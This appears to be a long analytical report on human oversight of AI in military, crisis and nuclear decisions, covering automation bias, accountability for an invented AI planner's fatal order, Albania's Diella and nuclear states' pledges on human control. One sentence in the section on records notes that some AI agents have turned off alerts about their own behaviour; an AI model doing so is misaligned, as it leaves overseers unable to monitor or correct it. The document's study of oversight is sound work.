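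People eventually caught the error, but the analyst and everyone who had passed the report on were also humans in the loop, and they had not stopped it. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch, because it formatted a chatbot's guess like ordinary intelligence. A commander would have had no obvious reason to treat the report differently. Shanahan had asked for officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments for nuclear decisions, and the case suggests that other intelligence needs the same disclosure.

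It's harder to say how much AI is to blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who worked on the first wargames with language models, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That is likely, but nobody has said publicly whether the analyst checked the claim and misjudged it or never checked it.

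Some of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Several thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. This doesn't contradict the West Point results, because Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians of the same age and didn't test older officers.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship and the missile strike on the school in Minab, and to look for other failures the government hasn't disclosed. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish either failure. Until investigators report, the case shows that AI-generated intelligence can get dangerously far through a chain of people,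 but not how often this happens.

### "The approval button"

The same month, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times, she argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

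Her testimony wasn't a study, but the ship is a good example of what she described. An officer could have carefully checked that the boarding was legal, that the aircraft had fuel and that the troops were ready, and still approved an operation based on an invented cargo.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment warned the same hearing against blaming AI for every problem. AI can help people verify intelligence and notice changes in satellite images, and commanders decide how much civilian harm to accept before any software runs. Those decisions matter in the dispute about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza. Keating repeats a report by *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, although as many as 10 per cent were wrong. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably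 incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

If they are right, more careful operators might not have changed much. A person who approves targets under a rule that allows one error in ten can follow the rule perfectly and still approve many wrong targets. To really check an AI planner, a government would have to examine such thresholds before a crisis as well as the planner's orders during one.

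### What would make the check stronger?

Training has the most direct evidence, but that evidence is only suggestive. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but they had also volunteered, scored much better in practice and taken the survey three years later. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but they say they can't prove that training caused it. If moderate knowledge goes with the most trust in AI, as the curve in the earlier experiment suggests, an afternoon's introduction could leave ministers more confident and no better at spotting errors. Repeated exercises in which the planner sometimes fails would probably teach them more.

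The strongest argument for a second independent system comes from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers could check sensors that didn't depend on the faulty computer. The second system needs its own data and methods, and preferably its own staff. After the strike on the school, Palantir changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. This is a sensible improvement, but it doesn't add a second system, because Maven is rechecking its own work. For the blackout, a better arrangement would be a small team that works from telephone calls and paper maps and writes its own assessment before seeing the planner's.

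A forced delay gives people a chance to find errors they would otherwise miss. Officials stopped the boarding shortly before it began, so an operation that started an hour earlier might have gone ahead. This is one incident, though, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether extra time helps. In the survey of nine countries, people relied on advice slightly more in the harder rounds, which gave them less time, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of the shorter time is unclear. An hour's delay would do little harm before calling up reservists but a great deal before rerouting power to a hospital. The delay also wouldn't help if ministers spent it rereading the planner's summary.

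Explanations from the planner would be of limited help in checking it. The experts in the Taiwan exercise wanted to know why the AI recommended an action, and a minister would surely want the same. But Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users think critically and verify the output independently. A language model can always write a convincing reason for its recommendation, but that may not be the real reason. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

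An explanation would be more useful if it included something the minister could check. "The neighbour is preparing to attack because of its troop movements" encourages her simply to agree. If the planner instead wrote, "This assessment depends on two photographs taken on Tuesday, and would be wrong if the columns have no fuel trucks", she could ask someone else whether the columns have fuel trucks.

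Recording dissent is the easiest of these measures to adopt, but there is almost no evidence about how it works with AI in crises. Each adviser would write down a view before seeing the planner's, and objections would go to the minister under the adviser's name. This could help because junior officials may be unwilling to contradict an impressive machine aloud, as the Taiwan exercise suggests. But keeping a record could distract an officer who has minutes to decide and should be looking at the radar. Petrov later received a reprimand for failing to keep his log during the alarm. Advisers may also object to everything if a written objection protects them from blame later.

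Records would let an inspector measure how well the check works. A 98 per cent approval rate, for example, could mean that the planner is excellent or that ministers aren't reading its proposals. To tell the difference, a ministry could secretly insert faulty plans into its exercises and count how many the ministers reject. Mysyshyn recommends testing systems under realistic time pressure and checking whether operators can interrupt them. Such a test would probably embarrass some senior people, which is a reason to have someone outside the ministry run it.

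### When a weak check does harm

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they require with research on how people use algorithms. He found that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for. The requirement then makes a bad system look acceptable, because a government can answer any objection by pointing to the human overseer. The government may therefore adopt software it wouldn't have risked using without one.

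This argument applies well to an AI planner. A parliament that would refuse to let software call up reservists might agree if a minister had to approve every order. If the minister then rejects only a few of the software's bad orders, the parliament has accepted nearly all the risk it would otherwise have refused, because it relied on a safeguard that hardly works.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency claims. The public would then review that evidence before the agency could adopt the system. His argument doesn't show that governments should remove people from these decisions, because without them nobody would have stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

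A grid operator could plausibly meet this standard. It could give its engineers a hundred switching plans, ten of them dangerous, and count how many of the ten they catch in the time they would have during a blackout. A ministry would struggle to test a minister's judgement about the reservists in the same way, because nobody could establish the right answers.

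## Who answers when the planner is wrong?

The law nearly always leaves some official formally responsible for what an AI planner does. It is much less clear whether that official would deserve the blame, or whether anyone could find out what had gone wrong. In the three-day blackout, for example, many people might have to answer for a single bad order.

### One wrong order

On the second night, the planner in the invented country reports that a convoy of lorries heading for a substation probably carries saboteurs. It drafts an order for soldiers to block the road and fire if the lorries don't stop. The drivers miss the soldiers' signal in the dark, and the soldiers kill three of them. The dead were electricians on their way to repair the substation. Their employer had registered the lorries that week, but the planner was using an older copy of the vehicle register.

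| Who | What they did | Their defence | The weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Passed the order on after 40 seconds | Her job was to catch conflicting orders, and she couldn't see the register | She never asked what the warning rested on |
| Minister | Signed an 80-step plan that allowed force to protect substations | She approved a policy, and officials told her the planner had passed its tests | She didn't ask what the tests covered |
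| Commander | Sent the soldiers | The order looked lawful, and with the phones down he couldn't check it | He could have put a lit barrier further up the road |
| Agency | Bought the planner and connected it to the register | The developer vouched for the planner, and another ministry kept the register | It let the planner use old data without a warning |
| Developer | Built the planner | The contract told staff to verify any order involving force | It knew they would have less than a minute |

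Every defence is partly true. An essay from E-International Relations (2022) helps explain why by treating a military decision as the result of a process rather than a single moment. By the time the commander acted, the planner had flagged vehicles as suspicious and selected a response to propose, so an inquiry that began with his signature would miss most of the causes.

Five parties share the fault here. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and a patient inquiry could divide the blame among them. A responsibility gap is worse, because no person can fairly be blamed for the harm.

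### The responsibility gap

Suppose instead that the register was up to date, the tests were thorough and everyone was careful, but the planner flagged the convoy because of an odd combination of speed, route and radio silence that nobody had foreseen. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would produce such cases. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But if neither can predict the machine's behaviour even in principle, Matthias argued, neither can be responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible in these cases.

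In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He considered who could answer for a war crime committed by one. The programmers may have warned the army about the risks, the officer who sends the weapon doesn't control what it chooses, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to answer for deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

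The usual reply is that whoever deploys the system is answerable, because they chose to deploy it. People can often predict that a system will make errors, even if nobody can predict a particular one. Suppose tests had found one dangerous order in every 1,000, and the planner issues 5,000 orders during the blackout. The minister should expect about five dangerous orders, and the chance of none is below 1 per cent. She could have known that an accident of this kind was very likely, even though she couldn't have known that electricians would die at that substation. Many legal systems similarly make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for injuries it causes, even if he was careful.

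This reply works well for compensation and political responsibility, since a government can pay the families and a minister can resign without anyone proving guilt. It works less well for criminal punishment. If the planner was expected to save hundreds of lives and the minister took good advice, imprisoning her for the three deaths would seem unjust. But if nobody had measured the error rate, using the planner may have been reckless, in which case there is no gap. The gap seems real but fairly narrow, remaining where the decision to deploy was reasonable and the error was a surprise. People already accept some accidents of that kind, such as a bridge failing because of an unknown flaw in the steel.

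### The moral crumple zone

People often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

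One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. They took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The operators made mistakes, but they were relying on a misleading indicator.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 also fits the pattern, though less closely. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her, and federal investigators found that its software had never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. They also criticized Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had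 given her the job of watching software that usually worked, which people are known to do badly.

The operator in the blackout is in a similar position. Her name is on the order, and blaming her would suit the minister, the agency and the developer. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility don't match. A rule that a human must approve every order could create that gap by making the operator legally responsible for an order based on facts she couldn't check. It would be fairer to judge her by whether she had enough time, information and authority to refuse it.

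### What a commander should have known

Under military law's doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a crime he neither committed nor ordered. He is guilty if forces under his effective control committed it, he knew or should have known about it, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets this standard for military commanders. The standard for a civilian superior, such as a minister, is harder to prove because prosecutors must show that she knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

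Command responsibility fits an AI planner badly because it requires a crime by someone under the commander. Suppose the neighbouring country had invaded and the soldiers had shot the electricians during the war. The soldiers honestly believed they were firing at saboteurs, so they would probably have committed no war crime, and a program can't commit one.

The commander could still be liable for what he did himself, because the laws of war require him to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the planner had wrongly flagged three civilian convoys the day before and he had read the reports, he could hardly claim he didn't know it made such mistakes. If he had received the reports and ignored them, a prosecutor could argue that he should have known. But this depends on somebody recording the planner's mistakes and telling the people who rely on it. Even if no individual is guilty, the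 state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation.

### Who may hold public power?

Outside war, responsibility depends largely on who had the legal power to give the order. Section 301 of Title 3 of the US Code lets a president delegate his legal functions to the head of a department or agency, or to an official there whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. He must do it in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, and he can revoke it at any time. Under the section, he remains responsible for what the official does. An AI planner is neither an agency head nor a Senate-confirmed official, so a president couldn't use this section to delegate anything to it.

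Section 301 is a weaker barrier than it seems. The next section of the code preserves any inherent right to delegate that the president already has, and his command of the armed forces comes from the Constitution. He could also delegate a function to a Senate-confirmed official who then signs whatever the planner drafts, because Section 301 specifies who holds the power but not how much of the thinking that official must do.

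Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision in an individual case only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. During a blackout, a law could let software grant a fixed payment to every household that had been without power for 48 hours, but the software couldn't decide on its own which of two districts deserved an exemption from a curfew.

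### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that it would make public contracts completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot, according to IntelliNews's *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

Albania's president never appointed Diella as a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Diella was missing from the official list of 16 cabinet members, and that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons (human beings). According to AI World, the decree also made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Legal responsibility therefore lay with Rama from the start.

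Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement, and the Constitutional Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, as Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reports. The court published its reasons a month later. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* reports that it dismissed the case on procedural grounds, because the decrees were addressed to one person and laid down no general rule, and because the members had no standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers.

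The judges nevertheless described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They wrote that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the body or official who holds the power remains accountable for everything done through AI. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, the court also wanted clear legislation for such systems and a way to suspend them if someone might have manipulated their data.

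The court made clear that giving software a title doesn't transfer responsibility to it, but Diella was an easy case because Rama had said he wasn't delegating final decisions to it, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian account of an El País report. By August 2026 the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The court didn't have to consider a harder case, such as an official who approves 500 AI rankings a day without reading them.

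Albanians have also struggled to know whom to hold responsible. Opposition politicians asked whether the police would arrest the programmer if Diella helped someone commit fraud. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella's avatar, sued the Council of Ministers, the state IT agency, a private company and Rama, as DW reports. A court refused to suspend Diella but let Bisha's case proceed, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

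Prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews notes that Diella's development isn't among the suspect contracts and that nobody had been indicted by August. The people who choose an AI system's data and settings can still take bribes.

### Would a planner that never erred have the right to decide?

Even if an AI planner never made a mistake, people could still object that it had no right to govern them.

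The case for letting the planner decide rests on results. If 40 more patients would die if a minister divided the diesel instead of the planner, insisting that she decide would lead to those deaths. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by trusting their own judgement. An unerring planner would have a good claim to run the power grid by that standard. Rama defended Diella on similar grounds, arguing that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals, in a country where everyone knows someone. Democracies also let unelected judges and central bankers make important decisions, partly because they expect better results.

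David Estlund, a political philosopher, argued that being right doesn't give someone the authority to rule. A doctor who is right about someone's diet still isn't entitled to control what that person eats. On this view, political power requires a procedure that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. Artan Fuga, a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that placing technical rationality above political accountability risks "erasing democracy itself". Judges and central bankers are a weaker precedent for an AI planner than they seem, because they usually give reasons, their powers have legal limits, and someone appoints their successors.

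The meaning of "never erred" is also unclear. A planner can be right or wrong about how many hours of fuel a hospital has left. But if it has to choose between a ward of premature babies and a ward of dialysis patients, people may disagree about the answer even if they agree on the facts. Its choice can be called correct only if someone has already decided whose needs come first. An elected government could rank those needs beforehand and let an accurate planner apply the ranking, which seems legitimate if parliament can see and change it. It is much harder to imagine handling a decision to go to war this way, and even Raz accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

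A parliament could vote to hand all its powers to the planner, so the transfer would have democratic approval at least once. Voters would still need a way to take those powers back, which could be difficult if the planner controlled the police rosters and the phone network. The argument that good results justify giving the planner power is therefore most convincing for narrow technical tasks that people can easily take back.

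### Records, suppliers and parliaments

An inquiry into the shooting of the electricians would need the planner's exact inputs, its instructions and settings, the model version, the options it rejected, every later change to the order, and a record of what the operator saw and for how long. Investigators might then discover the age of the vehicle register in an afternoon. A summary of the inputs wouldn't be enough, because small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs, as the military ethics scholar Joseph Chapa told the congressional hearing covered by Military Times. An independent body should hold a copy of the records, since agencies have reasons to get rid of embarrassing ones and some AI agents have already turned off alerts about their own behaviour.

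Suppliers know most about how a planner works, but the law may protect them. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court ruled that a contractor can escape liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. A developer could try this defence after the shooting, though it might struggle to show that anyone had precisely specified the behaviour of a model that learned from data.

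The European Union has moved the other way for ordinary products. Its 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim for a defect without proving negligence, if the product went on the market after 9 December 2026. A government buying a crisis planner could also require the supplier, by contract, to preserve old versions, help investigators and pay a share of the damages. But if the supplier paid all the damages, the agency would have less reason to check its own data.

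Legislators can't question officials about a system that the legislators don't know exists. The US president must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, but a civil emergency planner might not count as one. Presidents also keep draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, ready for extreme emergencies, and have never published a current set. For a secret planner, a reasonable minimum would be a committee with security clearances, its own technical staff and access to test results and logs. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made the more modest proposal of adding AI involvement to the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties. That would take little extra work, but it would cover only incidents the Pentagon had identified and reported.

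### Can the Pentagon investigate its own mistakes?

Even complete logs are useless without people to examine them. In August 2022 the US Defense Department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found in a report dated 13 May that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. The department then regressed and had fully met none by the deadline at the end of September.

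The programme declined after two senior officials proposed in February 2025 to abolish or shrink parts of it. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but components of the department acted as if he had. Specialist staff left or moved to other jobs, and the senior steering committee stopped meeting. The Army also stopped paying for a platform to store and report data on civilian harm, shortly before its planned launch. Federal law requires the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the platform was meant to help the center fulfil three of its nine legal purposes.

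The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department might be failing to comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which is also a legal requirement. The policy chief did not agree that he needed a plan to comply, so the recommendation remained unresolved. The Joint Staff disputed several findings but supplied no new evidence, according to the review.

One of those disputes, over the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty, matters particularly for AI. The plan told the Joint Staff to standardize those terms, and the inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent. If an order says that a convoy "probably" carries saboteurs, the AI planner's estimate might be 55 per cent while the soldier assumes 90. An investigator would need to know which figure the word was supposed to convey.

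Some critics think the review was too mild. The former head of harm assessments at the protection centre called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security, a law and policy site, reports concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office, but says many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in conflict. The Intercept also reported that in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers told the defence secretary that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law.

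Although the review was not about AI, an inquiry into a strike that AI had influenced would need the same records and staff, as well as people who understood the software. On the day the review came out, the commander overseeing the war with Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept reported in July that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. The assistant could help a reduced staff assess more cases, but if it used the same outdated map as the targeting software, it could repeat the original mistake and find nothing wrong with the strike.

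## What have nuclear-armed states said about AI and the use of nuclear weapons?

The United States, China, Britain and France have said publicly that people will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India and Pakistan have rules that reserve this decision for people, but didn't write them with AI in mind. North Korea and Israel have made no comparable promise. A government could keep most of these promises while letting AI produce the warning, the analysis and the list of options that its leader sees before deciding.

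### What the nine states have said

| State | Form and date | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | Joint paper for a treaty conference, 2022 | They will "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human stays in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
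| Britain | Defence AI strategy, 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| United States and China | Leaders' meeting, 16 November 2024 | Both affirm the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| United States | Defence authorization act for 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action to carry out the president's decision |
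| Russia | Nuclear doctrine, 2024 | The president decides on nuclear use; nothing specific to AI |
| India | Nuclear doctrine, 2003 | Only the civilian political leadership can authorize retaliation; nothing specific to AI |
| Pakistan | Law on its National Command Authority, 2010 | A council under the prime minister controls the nuclear forces; nothing specific to AI |
| North Korea | Law on nuclear forces, 2022 | Kim Jong Un decides, but the forces strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system |
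| Israel | No statement | It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons |

The 2022 joint paper contains the broadest promise. In it, the three governments promised human control over actions critical to "informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as executing it, so the promise covers at least some of the work on warnings and options. They wrote the paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to build the weapons.

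In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the information behind that decision, but it is a rare joint commitment by two rival nuclear powers.

A month later, Congress put its own wording into the defence authorization act, the yearly law that sets American military policy. The wording is a statement of policy, so it directs the Pentagon but sets no penalty for departing from it. Unlike a sentence agreed at a summit, it is law, and it remained so when President Trump took office in January 2025.

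The number of states that have made these pledges depends on what counts as a pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, puts the number at four of the five major nuclear powers, all but Russia. A generous count reaches seven by adding Russia, India and Pakistan, because their rules already name the people who decide. But those rules were meant to settle which person is in charge, and they don't specify what software may do.

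North Korea's law is the most worrying of these texts because it openly threatens retaliation without a fresh decision by the leader. The Soviet Union never openly made that threat about Perimeter, its semi-automatic system. The law's word "automatically" needn't refer to AI, or even to a machine, because officers could hold standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim, an arrangement called pre-delegation. North Korea and Israel both spoke about other nuclear resolutions at a UN committee in October 2025 and didn't mention AI, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

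### Does the Pentagon have rules for AI in nuclear command?

The Federation of American Scientists reported that, in 2025, workshop participants knew of no agreed US guidance for judging where AI could enter NC3, the nuclear command network. They also knew of no agreed way to compare AI with other means of getting the same benefit, such as changing doctrine to give the president more time. Because the workshop was unclassified, secret rules may have existed. The Pentagon may also have written some since.

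Participants said that AI was already in use, mainly in early warning and signals processing, where older, rule-based software combines data from several command centres. It was unclear whether the United States was considering generative AI. Participants saw little danger in using AI for maintenance and logistics, and much more in using it for war plans, targeting and advice to leaders.

The American network contains over 200 separate programs, and much of it is too old to run modern AI. The Federation sees this as a chance to write the rules before the new equipment arrives. A sentence about the president's decision is little help to an engineer working on one of those programs, who would need to know, for example, whether a model may discard a radar signal as noise before any officer has seen it.

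The Trump administration has expressed its views on AI at the UN mostly by voting against resolutions. In autumn 2025 it opposed a general resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported a similar one the year before. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), an editorial for a disarmament newsletter, also quotes them as calling UN attempts to settle the future of AI "a gross violation of national sovereignty". These remarks show that the administration dislikes UN rules on AI, but they don't show that it wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. Its objection to the separate nuclear resolution was milder.

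### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, all of which apply until states have eliminated nuclear weapons or concern the next year's agenda:

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
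2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and explain how they will put it into practice. The policies should also rule out systems that autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. States should tell relevant forums about these measures voluntarily, as far as national security allows.
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures through the existing disarmament bodies.
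4. It puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The resolution isn't legally binding, despite the word "demands". Mexico, which proposed it, told the committee that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism. Mexico had consulted other governments since July and softened the text during that time. Egypt voted for the final text but regretted that it had lost much of its original ambition, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

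The final vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted against the resolution, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

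Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate told the committee that states with nuclear weapons should first discuss the subject among themselves, as part of a wider conversation about strategic stability. He also called the resolution premature because states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so each could interpret a commitment as it liked. He was right about the definitions, though the objection may also have been convenient for a country that didn't want a commitment.

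France delivered its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the three governments could not support a text that left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as checking that a state has dismantled its weapons. The complaint was accurate, but it did not have to lead to a vote against the resolution. Australia also wanted more about the opportunities and voted in favour, while Japan abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities.

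China abstained, but RSIS reports that its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan argued that the text left out dangers outside command systems and didn't account for differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose. India explained its votes on several other nuclear resolutions in the committee but didn't speak about this one.

Four governments that had promised human control did not vote for a resolution demanding it. One likely reason is that the resolution goes further than their promises. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Assembly demanded control and oversight of the whole command system. A state whose software already sorts satellite signals without a person approving each step might worry that others would accuse it of a breach. The resolution's second paragraph also asks governments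 to publish how they keep control, and they have always been reluctant to disclose anything about these systems. RSIS suggests that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

Some supporters found the text too vague. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text didn't address what human control requires for nuclear weapons or set out the follow-up work concretely enough. It also objected to a paragraph listing malfunction and intrusion among the dangers, because these affect all digital systems, and thought the paragraph might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

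It is unclear whether the Assembly voted on the subject again in autumn 2026. The agenda item allowed states to propose a new text but didn't require one. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the committee voted 150 to 7 that October, with 25 abstentions, for a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons. The resolution noted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had failed to reach a consensus in May, so the main treaty forum for the five recognized nuclear powers hadn't produced an agreed text that year on AI or anything else.

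### The call from the ban-treaty states

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, in the declaration from the treaty's first review conference. The treaty took effect in 2021 and bans nuclear weapons outright for its members. *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the declaration. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty took part, and 46 more came as observers.

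The declaration names early-warning systems alongside command, control and communications. This is useful because a false warning can mislead even a president who keeps complete control of the launch. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, described a similar problem at a campaigners' forum a few days before the declaration. He said AI's speed could leave less time to deliberate and calm a crisis, and that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complicated machines as well as other countries' intentions. He accepted that AI could help identify threats more accurately.

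The call does not bind the nuclear powers, which reject the treaty, but its supporters hope to influence them indirectly. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and that France had expanded its compensation law during it. The timing suggests that the conference may have influenced both governments, but neither needed to reveal or change anything about its command systems to help test victims.

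### What could a state do without breaking its promise?

Suppose that one AI model classifies a burst of heat over the ocean as a missile launch, and another drafts three responses, all of them nuclear. The president has seven minutes to decide and chooses one of the three. Because a person made the decision, this does not break the promise that Biden and Xi made, but the result is different under the other texts.

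| Text | AI issues the warning with no human check | AI drafts every option | AI launches by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | Ruled out, if the step is "critical" | Ruled out, unless people are really involved | Ruled out |
| British strategy, 2022 | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Ruled out |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
| US defence act for 2025 | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Ruled out |
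| Resolution 80/23 (not binding) | Ruled out | Depends on what counts as oversight | Ruled out |

These are interpretations of short texts, and a government's lawyers might read them differently. The word "critical" in the 2022 paper can be interpreted in many ways. A government could say that a model that only filters radar noise isn't critical, but the model would become critical if it filtered out a missile or let through a flock of birds.

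The options a leader is given may matter as much as the warning. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that an algorithm could give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. In the example, nobody overruled the president, but her options did not include telephoning the other side. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American policy group, calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient.

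There is no agreed definition of AI. In nuclear command, RSIS uses the term for systems that learn from large sets of data rather than follow rules that programmers wrote. The Federation of American Scientists also includes rule-based software, which it calls classic AI. The software that the United States already uses to combine warning data is AI by the Federation's definition but not by RSIS's. RSIS's definition would also exclude a fully automatic launch system built from fixed rules, although such a system would be as dangerous as one built from a language model.

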